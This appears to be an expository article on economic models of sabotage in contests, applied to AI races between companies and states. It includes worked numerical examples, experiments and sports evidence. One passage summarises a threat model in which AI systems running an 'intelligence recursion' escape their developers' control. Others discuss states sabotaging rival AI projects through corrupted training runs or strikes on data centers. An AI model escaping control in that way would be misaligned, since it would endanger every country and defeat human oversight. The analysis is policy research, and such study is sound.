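# Sabotage in technology races and threats to disable a rival's dangerous AI project

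## Races, sabotage and a danger that everyone shares

A technology race is a competition in which companies or states spend heavily to reach a new capability before their rivals do. In some races, they can also damage their rivals' projects, an option that economists have modeled as sabotage since the 1980s. The race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made sabotage a subject of security policy. Many researchers fear that this race could end in catastrophe for winners and losers alike. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can restrain one another by threatening to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such threats might slow a dangerous race, but they might also start a war.

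### Contests and racing effort

Economists use the word contest for a competition in which each side spends resources, which it cannot recover, to raise its chance of winning a prize. For example, two colleagues might work long evenings for a year to win the same manager's job, and the one who loses cannot get that time back. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, lists lobbying, legal disputes, patent races and war among other examples.

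In the usual model, a contestant's expected payoff is what it gets if it loses, plus its chance of winning times the extra value of winning, minus the cost of its effort. So a great deal hangs on how effort turns into a chance of winning. The formula that makes this conversion is the contest success function, and the simplest version just takes each side's share of the total:

A's chance of winning = A's effort ÷ (A's effort + B's effort)

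If A spends 60 and B spends 40, A wins six times in ten. B can still win despite spending less, so the model suits contests where luck plays a part. If both sides double their spending, the odds stay the same, because much of what each side spends only cancels out the other's spending.

A contestant's racing effort is the resources it puts into its own project. For the leading AI companies this is largely compute, meaning chips, data centers and the electricity to run them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three such companies competing for commercial leadership. Each decides what share of its compute to use for research that makes its models more capable, and compute used for research cannot also serve customers. Gan's success function differs a little from the one above because the odds depend on when the companies reach the finish. Each company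 still faces the same temptation, since more research lets it finish earlier and so improves its odds.

### What sabotage adds

A competitor commits sabotage when it takes on expense or risk to damage a rival's chance of winning, without improving its own work. Chowdhury and Gürtler recount a pure case from the 1890s. John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, paid salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. His men did not have to sell any of his machines. Besides paying for the work itself, a saboteur may have to spend money on hiding it and may be punished if it is discovered. In AI, sabotage might mean hackers quietly spoiling a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a model, or, at the extreme, a missile strike on the data center.

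Once sabotage is possible, the useful measure of how far a side has got is its effective progress, which is what remains of its racing effort after the rival's sabotage. The money it has spent no longer measures this.

Suppose again that A has made 60 units of progress and B has made 40, and that B wants even odds of winning. B can spend more to reach 60, or it can wreck 20 units of A's work so that both are at 40. Either way, B's chance of winning is one half, but the two projects' total progress is 120 units after the extra spending and only 80 after the sabotage.

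In most settings that difference is a plain loss. Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that sabotage generally lowers welfare, because it uses up resources on nothing productive and destroys valuable output besides. Suppose, however, that progress itself is what endangers people. Then the missing 40 units could be the best thing about the sabotage. (The arithmetic holds everyone's behavior still, of course. A contestant who expects sabotage may well change its own effort, and so may its rival.)

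### The shared loss

In some races, the contestants face a shared loss, which is the harm they all suffer if the race ends in catastrophe, whoever caused it. In Gan's model of the three companies, for example, a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all three.

When each company decides whether to speed up, it counts the whole benefit of its better odds, which it keeps, but only the part of the added danger that threatens its own stake. That part is about a third of the total, and its competitors bear the rest. Because all three companies reason this way, they all go faster than they would if they chose a pace together.

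In Gan's main scenario, the dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The three racing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them to the pace that is best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

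These figures should not be read as forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also reports results for 25 percent. Gan also sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength makes the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model provides no evidence of how strong that pull is. The model is more useful for showing how its parts fit together. Removing only the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 percent in the milder scenario. These shares depend on the order in which Gan removes the two forces, which are the contest and each company's neglect of the danger to others. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in the milder scenario.

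That is still a large part, which gives some reason to think that a threat to take the prize away could help. Gan does not test this, because the companies in the model choose their own research share and cannot interfere with one another's work. The model does suggest that gentler remedies fall short. When one company holds back alone, its competitors slow only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the race goes on as before.

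### Two reasons to want a rival stopped

In a race between states, the winner may gain power over the losers, so a state may see a rival's project as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the state has reason for alarm however the rival's project turns out.

A state may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* sees this risk especially in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs the next. The paper gives the example of a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if all this labor sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that people who started such a process and ran it at full speed would probably lose control of it. An AI that escaped in this way would be as dangerous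 to other countries as to its owner.

It may also fear the project's success. A state that kept control of a vastly superior AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist it militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" for much the same thing. They list several possible routes to it, including AI that reveals the position of every nuclear submarine and a missile defense good enough to stop an enemy from striking back. Either would weaken the nuclear deterrent that the other great powers now rely on.

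A rival state usually fears both that an AI project will escape control and that it will give its owner dominance, but better safeguards reduce the first danger and can increase the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 20 percent chance of escaping control and a 50 percent chance of giving its owner dominance, and otherwise has little effect. If the rival counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss of 50, its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 50, or 45. Now suppose the owner improves its safeguards, which cuts the chance of escape to 5 percent and raises the chance of dominance to 65 percent. The rival's expected loss becomes 0.05 × 100 + 0.65 × 50, or 37.5. It has nearly as much reason as before to want the project stopped, even though the project is only a quarter as likely to escape. If the rival thought domination as bad as catastrophe, the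 improvement would not reduce its expected loss.

So a state cannot dissuade its rivals from sabotage through safety work alone. It would also have to convince them that it will not use a successful AI project against them.

Fear of a rival's success also makes a state more willing to take risks itself. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They worry that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 percent or greater chance of disaster if the alternative were to fall behind.

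### Why states might sabotage, or only threaten to

Patterson wanted a market for cash registers to exist, and his salesmen practiced sabotage so that he would be the one to serve it. A state could likewise attack a rival's AI project to gain time for its own.

A saboteur who wants to prevent a disaster, rather than win a race, wants nobody to reach the dangerous point. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Whoever released it was presumably trying to keep Iran from getting a bomb, not racing Iran to enrich uranium.

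Sabotage meant to overtake a rival can look identical to sabotage meant to protect the world from the rival's project. A corrupted training run sets the project back either way, and the attacker has every reason to claim the protective motive. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a related point about punishment, which differs from sabotage in that the punisher often expects no material gain. They argue that this difference vanishes when a powerful party can bend the rules in its own favor, and they cite the Burmese military's detention of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won 59 percent of the vote in the 1990 election. One rough test of motive in the AI case would be whether the saboteur accepts the same limits on its own work. A state fails that test if it disables a rival's project as too dangerous and then races ahead with a similar one.

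Threatened sabotage is different, because the threat works only if nobody has to carry it out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. They say that actual sabotage may occur in such a world, but that the threat alone could be enough.

This is deterrence, which means keeping a rival from acting by threatening to harm it if it does. Deterrence also requires assurance, the less discussed promise that a rival who complies will not be attacked. Without that promise, the threat gives a rival no reason to comply, since a government that expects to lose its data centers either way may as well race and hope to finish first.

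When deterrence fails, the state that made the threat has to back down or carry it out. Carrying it out may amount to a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger or more dangerous later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered this kind of attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear program.

### Where matters stand

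The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI is helping with the research. The estimate is loose. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work.

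If that is roughly right, governments may soon have to decide whether to threaten sabotage. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and would prefer an internationally agreed halt, rate the dangers of several possible futures. In a world of light regulation, similar to today's, they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high and the risk of war as middling. In a world of threatened sabotage, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as middling. Because these ratings are words rather than numbers, they cannot be added up to show whether threatening sabotage lowers the total risk. A modest rise in the chance of war could be worth accepting for a large fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a large rise could lead to more deaths than the threat would prevent.

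## How sabotage changes a contest

In most economic models of sabotage, the worst outcome for a contestant is losing the race. These models leave out the danger of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, but they still show which rivals contestants are likely to attack and how the option of sabotage changes what contestants spend.

### A race between two states

Consider two states, A and B, racing for a prize worth V to the winner. (This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model from the published research.) Without seeing the other's choice, each state decides on its racing effort, x, and on its sabotage of the other, s. A unit of racing effort costs 1 and a unit of sabotage costs c. The rival's sabotage divides a state's racing effort:

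A's effective progress = x_A ÷ (1 + s_B)

If B does no sabotage, A keeps all its work. One unit of sabotage halves it, and four units leave A with a fifth. Each state's chance of winning is its share of the two states' total effective progress, so

A's expected payoff = V × A's share of effective progress − x_A − c × s_A

In a race where sabotage is impossible, extra spending by A raises its chance of winning at the rate x_B ÷ (x_A + x_B)², which is 1/(4x) when both states spend x. An extra unit of spending is therefore worth about V/(4x) to A. A keeps spending more as long as that value exceeds 1, so spending settles at V/4. For a prize of 100, each state spends 25, wins half the time and nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average.

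Now allow sabotage at a cost of 5 per unit. Multiplying the top and bottom of A's share by (1 + s_A)(1 + s_B) puts it in a more convenient form:

A's chance of winning = x_A(1 + s_A) ÷ [x_A(1 + s_A) + x_B(1 + s_B)]

Four units of sabotage against B thus improve A's odds as much as a fivefold increase in A's own racing effort. When the two states behave alike, the factor (1 + s) cancels out, so an extra unit of racing effort is still worth V/(4x) and each state still spends 25 on racing. By the same method, an extra unit of sabotage is worth V/(4(1 + s)). Setting that equal to its cost of 5 gives 1 + s = 5, so each state adds 4 units of sabotage at a total cost of 20. Each state's 25 units of racing effort then yield only 5 units of effective progress, and it nets 50 − 25 − 20 = 5.

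Neither side stops before four units of sabotage, because each of those units adds more to its expected winnings than it costs. Suppose B has chosen 25 units of effort and 4 of sabotage, and A has chosen the same effort but no sabotage. A then has a one-in-six chance of winning. A's first unit of sabotage raises its expected winnings by 11.9 and its fourth by 5.6. A fifth would add only 4.5, which is less than it costs.

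| | No sabotage, prize of 100 | Sabotage, prize of 100 | Sabotage, prize of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing effort of each state | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Units of sabotage by each state | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| What each state pays for sabotage | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Effective progress of each state | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Each state's chance of winning | one half | one half | one half |
| Net payoff of each state | 25 | 5 | 5 |

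Each state has an even chance of winning with or without sabotage, but with sabotage the two together spend 90 competing for a prize of 100. Doubling the prize doubles their racing effort, but the extra sabotage cancels the increase. In this model, effective progress and the net payoff both equal the unit cost of sabotage whenever the prize is more than four times that cost. This exact equality is specific to the formula, but it points to a more general result, that a state can gain when sabotage becomes more expensive for everyone. If better security raised the cost from 5 to 15 on both sides, each state would net 15 instead of 5. At a cost of 25 or more, neither would use sabotage.

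If A binds itself never to sabotage and B knows it, each state spends about 17 on racing, B adds about 2.5 units of sabotage, and A wins only 22 percent of the time. A still nets 5 because it spends nothing on sabotage, but B nets 48. Both states would do better if neither used sabotage than if both did, but each would do best as the only saboteur. An agreement to give up sabotage would therefore need a way to detect cheating.

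### Damage by percentage and damage by the piece

In the illustration, sabotage destroys a proportion of the rival's work. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-player contest in which sabotage works in this general way. It shows that the contest can be rewritten as one without sabotage, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort and the cost of effort is nonlinear. The illustration can be rewritten in a similar way. A's choices affect its odds only through the product x_A(1 + s_A), and once sabotage is worth using, the lowest cost of reaching a product of z is 2√(cz) − c. Each further unit of z costs less than the last because effort and sabotage amplify each other.

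Liu and colleagues find that sabotage can be heavier when the contestants are nearly equal in productivity, and that the more productive one does not necessarily suffer more of it. Both points show up in the illustration. If A gets 20 percent more out of each unit of racing effort than B does, both states still buy just under 4 units of sabotage, and so they damage each other equally. A nets about 10 and B about 1. Once A's advantage passes roughly 25 percent, B would lose by carrying on as before and would do better to spend nothing. (Liu and colleagues prove that their own model has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. The illustration is less well behaved, and with a gap that wide it has no steady outcome of the kind in the table.)

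Other economists assume that a unit of sabotage removes a fixed amount of the rival's work, however much there is. This assumption changes the conclusions a good deal. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover, 2020) gives an example with a prize of 80, in which each further unit of sabotage costs more than the one before. When both contestants are willing to sabotage, each puts 22 units into their own work and destroys 2 units of the other's, which leaves both with 20. If the prize doubled to 160, then by the same formulas each would put in 42 units of work and still destroy only 2 of the other's.

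When the contestants are level, adding a unit to one's own output shifts the odds as much as removing a unit from the rival's. A contestant therefore sabotages until one more unit of damage costs as much as one more unit of work, whatever the size of the prize.

Refusing to sabotage also reduces a contestant's payoff much less when damage comes in fixed amounts. In Klunover's example, a contestant who refuses on principle makes up for the expected damage by working harder, and still wins half the time against one who sabotages. The contestant who refuses nets 18 and the saboteur 19.3, compared with 5 and 48 in the illustration. Klunover also models a knockout tournament with two contestants of each type. In 53 percent of cases, the winner is one of the two who refuse to sabotage. Reaching the final is worth slightly more to them because they will spend nothing on sabotage there, so they try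 harder in the first round.

Sabotage of an AI project could do damage that grows with the project's size or damage that stays about the same. A hacker who corrupts a training run wastes all the compute used for it, so larger runs lose more. A missile that destroys one data center removes about the same capacity whether the rival owns two or twenty. If most attacks on AI projects resemble the corrupted training run, a more valuable prize should lead to more sabotage, and a side that holds back should put itself at a disadvantage. Those conclusions may not hold if most attacks resemble the missile strike.

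### Larger prizes

The best-known result in this literature is that a larger gap between what the winner and the losers receive gives contestants more reason to work and also more reason to undermine each other. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear 1989) uses this result to explain why personnel managers so often favor fairly equal pay, even though unequal pay should make people work harder. A contestant will sabotage up to the point where the downside of one more act equals the prize gap multiplied by the increase in the contestant's chance of winning. A firm can therefore reduce uncooperative behavior by narrowing the gap.

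Amegashie (2013), in an overview also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, points out that more equal pay weakens the motive to work as well as the motive to sabotage, so total output may rise or fall. The policy makes most sense where sabotage is already widespread. Liu and colleagues find that when an employer cannot achieve the ideal outcome, the best pay gap leaves some sabotage in place only if sabotage is easy but does little harm.

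How steeply sabotage rises with the prize depends on the model, as Klunover's example showed. Amegashie describes an earlier model of his in which contestants can first sabotage each other by raising their rivals' costs, and then compete. If the prize is below a certain size, they do not sabotage, and a larger prize makes them work harder. Above that size, a larger prize increases only sabotage, and productive effort stays constant. In the two-state illustration, racing effort keeps rising with the prize, but the amount of work that survives sabotage stops growing in much the same way.

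In a race for a decisive strategic advantage, the gap between winning and losing could hardly be larger. With no employer to narrow it, the states would have to do so themselves, for instance by promising to share the gains or respect the loser's independence. *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, a theoretical paper, suggests that contestants might sometimes moderate a contest without outside help. In its model, two unequal rivals first choose how large a prize to aim for, and a larger target makes their productive effort harder. Neither sabotages the other in equilibrium. But while a firm can easily state a sales target in advance, it is harder to see what would hold a state to a modest ambition after it had won.

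### More rivals

Adding contestants tends to reduce sabotage. Konrad's study of lobbying, *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000), calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because a saboteur who weakens one rival also helps all the others, who contribute nothing to the sabotage.

Suppose that several equally strong contestants compete for a prize of 100, that each one's chance of winning is proportional to its progress, and that any of them can pay 5 to halve one rival's progress. With two contestants, sabotage raises the saboteur's chance from 50 to 67 percent, a gain worth about 17. With three, it raises the chances of both the saboteur and the bystander from 33 to 40 percent, so the attack is worth about 7 to the saboteur. With ten, the saboteur and the eight bystanders each gain about half a percentage point, worth about 0.5, so a contestant who cares only about winning would not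 pay 5 for the attack.

Working harder on one's own project improves one's position against every rival at once, unlike sabotaging one of them. Effort therefore becomes more worthwhile relative to sabotage as the number of rivals grows. Konrad also found that the possibility of sabotage can increase lobbying effort and the share of the prize that the contestants collectively waste.

Little evidence bears directly on this argument. Chowdhury and Gürtler could cite only one experiment, by Harbring and Irlenbusch, in which the number of contestants made no difference. But that experiment did not test Konrad's reasoning, because each act of sabotage hurt all the saboteur's opponents at once, so no bystander could profit from it.

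If Konrad is right, we should expect sabotage to be worst in a race between two great powers. A third serious contender would make each state more reluctant to sabotage one rival, because doing so would also help the other.

### Which rival a saboteur attacks

A contestant with several rivals has to choose which one to sabotage. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, found that the more able members of an organization are attacked more. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, explains why this happens in contests with at least three contestants and a single prize. A contestant has to beat everyone to win. It will probably beat the weak rivals anyway, so it gains more by destroying a unit of output from the strongest rival, which is the most likely to beat it.

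Münster concludes from this reasoning that sabotage can give contestants of unequal ability the same chance of winning. Suppose that contestants care only about how much sabotage they do in total, not about how they divide it among their targets. If the first contestant had a better chance of winning than the second, a third could improve its own odds by moving a little sabotage from the second to the first, without doing more in total. Such shifts stop being worthwhile only when everyone has the same chance. In one of Münster's examples, two able contestants compete with one whose costs are up to two and a half times as high as theirs, and each of the three can still win one time in three.

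Sabotage does not always equalize the contestants' chances of winning. If one contestant is far ahead, the others direct all their sabotage at it, and it may still be the most likely winner. In Chen's model, unlike Münster's, the harm from one attack depends on how much damage others have already done to the same victim. The contestant with the highest expected output does not always suffer the most in Chen's model, because the damage depends on how good each contestant is at producing relative to sabotaging. In both models, a mediocre contestant can come out ahead of a better one.

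In Münster's model, contestants who are easy to hinder also attract more sabotage and win less often. A new employee who depends on colleagues for information is one example. An AI project with poor security might be in the same position, even if it were not the most advanced.

In Münster's model, where sabotage equalizes the chances of winning, an able contestant works harder than the others but is no more likely to win. Under many plausible assumptions about the burden of effort, it ends up worse off than its weaker rivals and may prefer to stay out. If the able stay out, the winner comes from among the least able.

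When a race runs over several rounds, contestants can see who is ahead. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) models three players who compete over two rounds. In the final round, the others concentrate their sabotage on a leader whom they can still catch. The players foresee this, so if they start level, none of them does any productive work in the first round, because taking the lead would only make them a target. They don't sabotage each other in that round either. If the players differ in ability, they may use the first round to attack the underdog, which Chowdhury and Gürtler explain as an attempt to knock a weak competitor out early.

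Sabotage is pointless against a leader the others can no longer catch, such as a player who has already won before the last round. A state that expected sabotage could slow down to avoid taking the lead, or hide its progress until its lead was too large to reverse. Gürtler and Münster's players can only slow down, because everyone sees the score.

Other features of a contest can turn sabotage away from the strongest. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model of two competing teams in which each attacks the other's weakest member, because a team needs everyone's contribution and losing the weakest member's work hurts it most. Rivals of an alliance that builds AI together might attack its least protected partner for a similar reason. The division of prizes also matters. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024) observe in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that winner-take-all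 contests may level the field and make the best contestant hard to identify. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that if everyone but the last contestant wins something, the weak are the natural targets, because each contestant only needs somebody else to finish last.

### Experiments with paid work

Saboteurs seldom leave records, so economists have mostly tested these ideas in experimental contests. In a 2005 experiment that Amegashie recounts, Harbring and Irlenbusch had groups of four participants compete for a prize. In one version the prizes were fixed beforehand, and in another a fifth participant played the employer and set them. Participants both worked and sabotaged more when the winner's prize was larger. They also sabotaged more when the employer had set the prizes. Chowdhury and Gürtler suspect that participants resented the employer, since the effect appeared when the employer was stingy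 and sabotage reduced the output the employer would receive.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009), a later experiment, again found that effort and sabotage both increase with the pay gap. According to Amegashie, participants sabotaged less when the instructions described the game as a workplace and called the act "sabotage". They also sabotaged less when they could talk with the employer, because the two sides agreed on a small pay gap in exchange for high output.

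Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) studied sabotage in a task closer to office work than reducing a stranger's score on a computer screen. They paid people to stuff envelopes and had them judge one another's work. Many participants sabotaged competitors, at no cost to themselves, by reporting fewer envelopes than the competitors had finished or by marking down their quality. Competitive pay raised effort only when such sabotage was impossible. When it was possible, people expected unfair reports and worked less.

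Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, used a similar design with 630 experienced vegetable packers in villages in West Bengal, India. Working in groups of three, the packers each had three minutes to pack tomatoes into a basket, and the best performer in the group won a larger payment. Under the most equal pay scheme, the winner received 600 rupees and the others 400 each. Under the least equal, the winner received 1,000 and the others 200 each. The total was 1,400 rupees in both cases, so only the inequality changed.

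In some sessions the packers counted and rated one another's tomatoes, and in others an outside expert did. The expert also checked the baskets in the peer-judged sessions without the packers' knowledge, which let Dugar and Kamei measure sabotage. The table shows average results for the 90 packers who judged one another and worked under both schemes.

| | Flat pay (600 or 400 rupees) | Steep pay (1,000 or 200 rupees) |
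|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes packed, by the expert's count | 87 | 103 |
| Tomatoes packed, by the peers' count | 86 | 99 |
| Quality, by the expert's rating | 83% | 72% |
| Quality, by the peers' rating | 77% | 51% |

Steeper pay made people pack faster and less carefully. It also widened the gap between the peers' quality ratings and the expert's from about 6 percentage points to 20. The peers' counts were distorted much less, presumably because a false count is harder to excuse than a harsh rating. In roughly 30 to 40 percent of the groups in the peer-judged sessions, the peers' scores produced a different ranking from the expert's.

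Dugar and Kamei then let the packers choose a scheme for one more round. Of those who judged one another, 91 percent chose the flat scheme over the steepest one. All 90 packers in the matching sessions with the expert chose the steep scheme, so inequality and competition were not what put off those who judged one another. In a further test, the steep scheme paid the winner 1,250 rupees and the others 250, while the flat scheme paid only 450 and 300. Packers who judged one another still avoided the steep scheme. Evidently, many people will give up money to escape a contest in which their rivals can sabotage them.

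These experiments differ from the two-state illustration on one point that matters for AI. In the illustration, expecting sabotage does not make anyone race less, but Carpenter and colleagues found that it reduced effort. So did a three-person experiment by Gürtler and others, which Chowdhury and Gürtler describe. Players who led before the final round were sabotaged more, and people worked less early on because they expected this. When the organizers kept the interim scores secret, early effort recovered. The results for the tomato packers fall in between. In the rounds with assigned schemes, steep pay led them to pack more tomatoes even though their peers would judge them. But in the final round, after they had seen how the judging went, steeper pay no longer improved their performance by the expert's measure.

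Rank alone can also motivate sabotage, even when there is no money to gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval that paid everyone a fixed wage and told participants how they ranked. Some could pay to worsen other people's results, which would improve only their own rank. Klunover reports that about half of those who had this option used it. The experiment also shows that many people decline to sabotage even when nobody would see them do it.

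The risk of revenge restrains some saboteurs. Harbring and colleagues found less sabotage when participants learned who had attacked them. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared people who faced the same competitor repeatedly with people who kept facing new ones. Those in fixed pairs chose sabotage less often, though some of their sabotage was heavier. But revenge can also provoke more revenge. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo in which retaliation could escalate, sometimes until everyone reached the worst possible outcome.

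### Football, judo and horse racing

Sport is the only field where officials routinely record who obstructed whom. Its rules also change, so researchers can compare behavior before and after.

Spain's top football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three in the mid-1990s. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams then started matches with more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. Chowdhury and Gürtler present this as support for Lazear, since a larger prize brought more productive effort and more sabotage. The fouls are better evidence of sabotage than the extra defenders, because defending is a legitimate part of the game. Another study of the same change, by del Corral and colleagues, found that teams already in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off, apparently because they took greater risks to stop the other side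 from playing when they had an extra point to protect.

Judo referees can penalize a fighter for sabotage, which here means blocking an opponent's attack in an unsporting way. In 2009 a new rule let each fighter do this once without penalty. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter compared the world championships of 2007 and 2009, a total of 1,422 fights by Amegashie's account, and found considerably more of this behavior after the change. Lower-ranked fighters did this more, and higher-ranked ones were more often the victims. The increase is what one would expect from a lighter penalty, but with only two championships to compare, other differences between them could have contributed.

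Judo has only two contestants at a time, so Münster's reason for attacking the strongest rival cannot explain who attacked whom. A better explanation is that weaker contestants gain less from honest effort and so turn to obstruction. Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, which covers 765 matches of Germany's top football league and uses betting odds to identify the favorites. Favorites relied more on successful tackles, and underdogs committed a larger share of the fouls. This may not have been entirely by choice, because a weaker team spends more of the match without the ball and so has more chances to foul.

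Close contests seem to encourage sabotage. In some British horse races, called handicaps, officials make the better horses carry extra weight so that the contest is closer. Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 races from 2010, which produced 2,564 allegations that a rider had interfered with a competitor and 847 guilty verdicts. Interference was substantially more likely in handicaps. Some of it must have been accidental bumping, since evenly matched horses run closer together, but the finding agrees with Liu and colleagues' theoretical result. If it holds for states, sabotage becomes more likely as a rival catches up in AI.

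### From workplaces and sport to states

The evidence on the direction of these effects is fairly good. People sabotage more when they have more to gain from winning and less when sabotage costs them more. They also tend to target whoever is keeping them from winning. Students, judo fighters and tomato packers all responded in these ways, and it would be surprising if governments did not. On that reasoning, a close AI race between two states for an enormous prize has most of the features that encourage sabotage.

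The size of these effects may not carry over to states. A footballer who fouls risks a red card and the participants in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment risked nothing, but a state that attacks another's data centers risks war. In the two-state illustration, sabotage disappears once a unit of it costs a quarter of the prize, so the prediction depends on how large that cost is for a government that fears retaliation, which can't be estimated from judo matches. Governments also get few chances to learn from experience, whereas the packers worked a round under each of two pay schemes before choosing between them.

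States also lack an organizer with the power to apply the usual remedies for sabotage, such as narrowing the prize gap, disqualifying cheats, keeping the scores secret or moving rivals to different buildings. Amegashie gives an example of separating rivals. Before its break-up, the American telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries, apparently because candidates who worked together at head office did more to undermine one another. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention war as a contest that nobody designs. States can imitate some of the remedies by treaty, but then they have to police one another.

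In the standard models, a contestant can work or attack but cannot defend itself. Chowdhury and Gürtler list defensive measures among the subjects that economists had yet to study, although firms spend heavily on them. One report they cite put data security at 8 to 24 percent of American firms' computing budgets. A state that expects sabotage would surely harden its data centers and move some of its work out of its rival's reach, perhaps using money it would otherwise have spent on the race.

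Finally, Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss exceptions to the rule that sabotage lowers welfare, which arise when effort is wasteful. Employees who want a promotion may spend their time flattering the boss, and the firm benefits if their colleagues' sabotage discourages them. Politicians who expose a rival's lies damage the rival's campaign, but they also inform voters and make lying less attractive. In these cases sabotage does good because the effort it discourages had no value to anyone else. Racing effort that could cause a shared loss would have negative value, but the standard models leave this out because they assume that somebody always wins the prize.

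## Sabotage when racing endangers everyone

So far, states A and B have had reason to fear progress only when it helped the other side win. Now suppose that each unit of effective progress, on either side, makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. Racing then endangers both states, and a state that sabotages its rival also protects itself.

### The two-state race with a shared loss

The numbers are again invented. The prize is still worth 100 and a unit of sabotage still costs 5. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.002 times the two states' total effective progress, and a catastrophe costs each state D = 500, so

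A's expected payoff = V × A's share of effective progress − x_A − c × s_A − 0.002 × D × total effective progress

For simplicity, the winner collects the prize even if a catastrophe follows, an assumption that matters little while the risk is small. Because 0.002 × 500 = 1, each unit of effective progress by either state raises each state's expected losses by 1.

If sabotage is impossible, an extra unit of racing effort still improves A's odds by an amount worth V/(4x). But it now reduces A's payoff by 2, with 1 for the effort itself and 1 for the added danger. Each state therefore spends until 100/(4x) = 2, which gives x = 12.5, half of what it would spend if progress were safe. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, and each state nets 50 − 12.5 − 25 = 12.5.

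If the states can also sabotage each other, two conditions have to hold when they behave alike:

Racing effort: V/(4x) = 1 + 1/(1 + s)

Sabotage: V/(4(1 + s)) + x/(1 + s)² = c

The new term, x/(1 + s)², is the progress that one more unit of sabotage takes away from the rival, and so also the reduction in the saboteur's own expected loss. Because this term is always positive, the shared loss raises the return to sabotage. When both states spend 12.5 on racing and neither has yet attacked, a little sabotage is worth 37.5 per unit, compared with 25 if progress were safe.

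The condition for racing effort has changed too. A state's own work endangers it less when its rival destroys most of that work, so each state races harder than it would without sabotage. Solving the two conditions together gives 1 + s = 2 + √14, or about 4.7 units of sabotage by each state, and racing effort of about 21.3. Only 3.7 units of each state's work survive, and the risk of catastrophe is about 1.5 percent.

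| | Racing effort of each state | Sabotage by each state | Risk of catastrophe | Net payoff of each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States count the danger, no sabotage | 12.5 | 0 | 5% | 12.5 |
| States count the danger, sabotage | 21.3 | 4.7 | 1.5% | −2.4 |
| States ignore the danger, no sabotage | 25 | 0 | 10% | −25 |
| States ignore the danger, sabotage | 25 | 4 | 2% | −5 |

If the states take the danger into account, sabotage cuts the risk by more than two thirds but leaves both worse off. It lowers each state's expected losses by 17.6, but each puts 23.7 into sabotage and 8.8 more into racing. Neither can escape by giving up, because if A stopped racing and sabotaging while B carried on, all of B's 21.3 units of work would survive, and A's expected loss would be 21.3 instead of 2.4.

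If the states ignore the danger when they choose, they race so hard that sabotage leaves them better off. The payoffs in the table include the danger even when the states overlook it. The case for sabotage is therefore stronger when the states' judgment is worse.

Countries outside the race benefit either way, since they share the danger but spend nothing on sabotage. When the contestants take the danger into account, a bystander that would also lose 500 in a catastrophe gains 17.6. Two such bystanders gain more in total than A and B lose.

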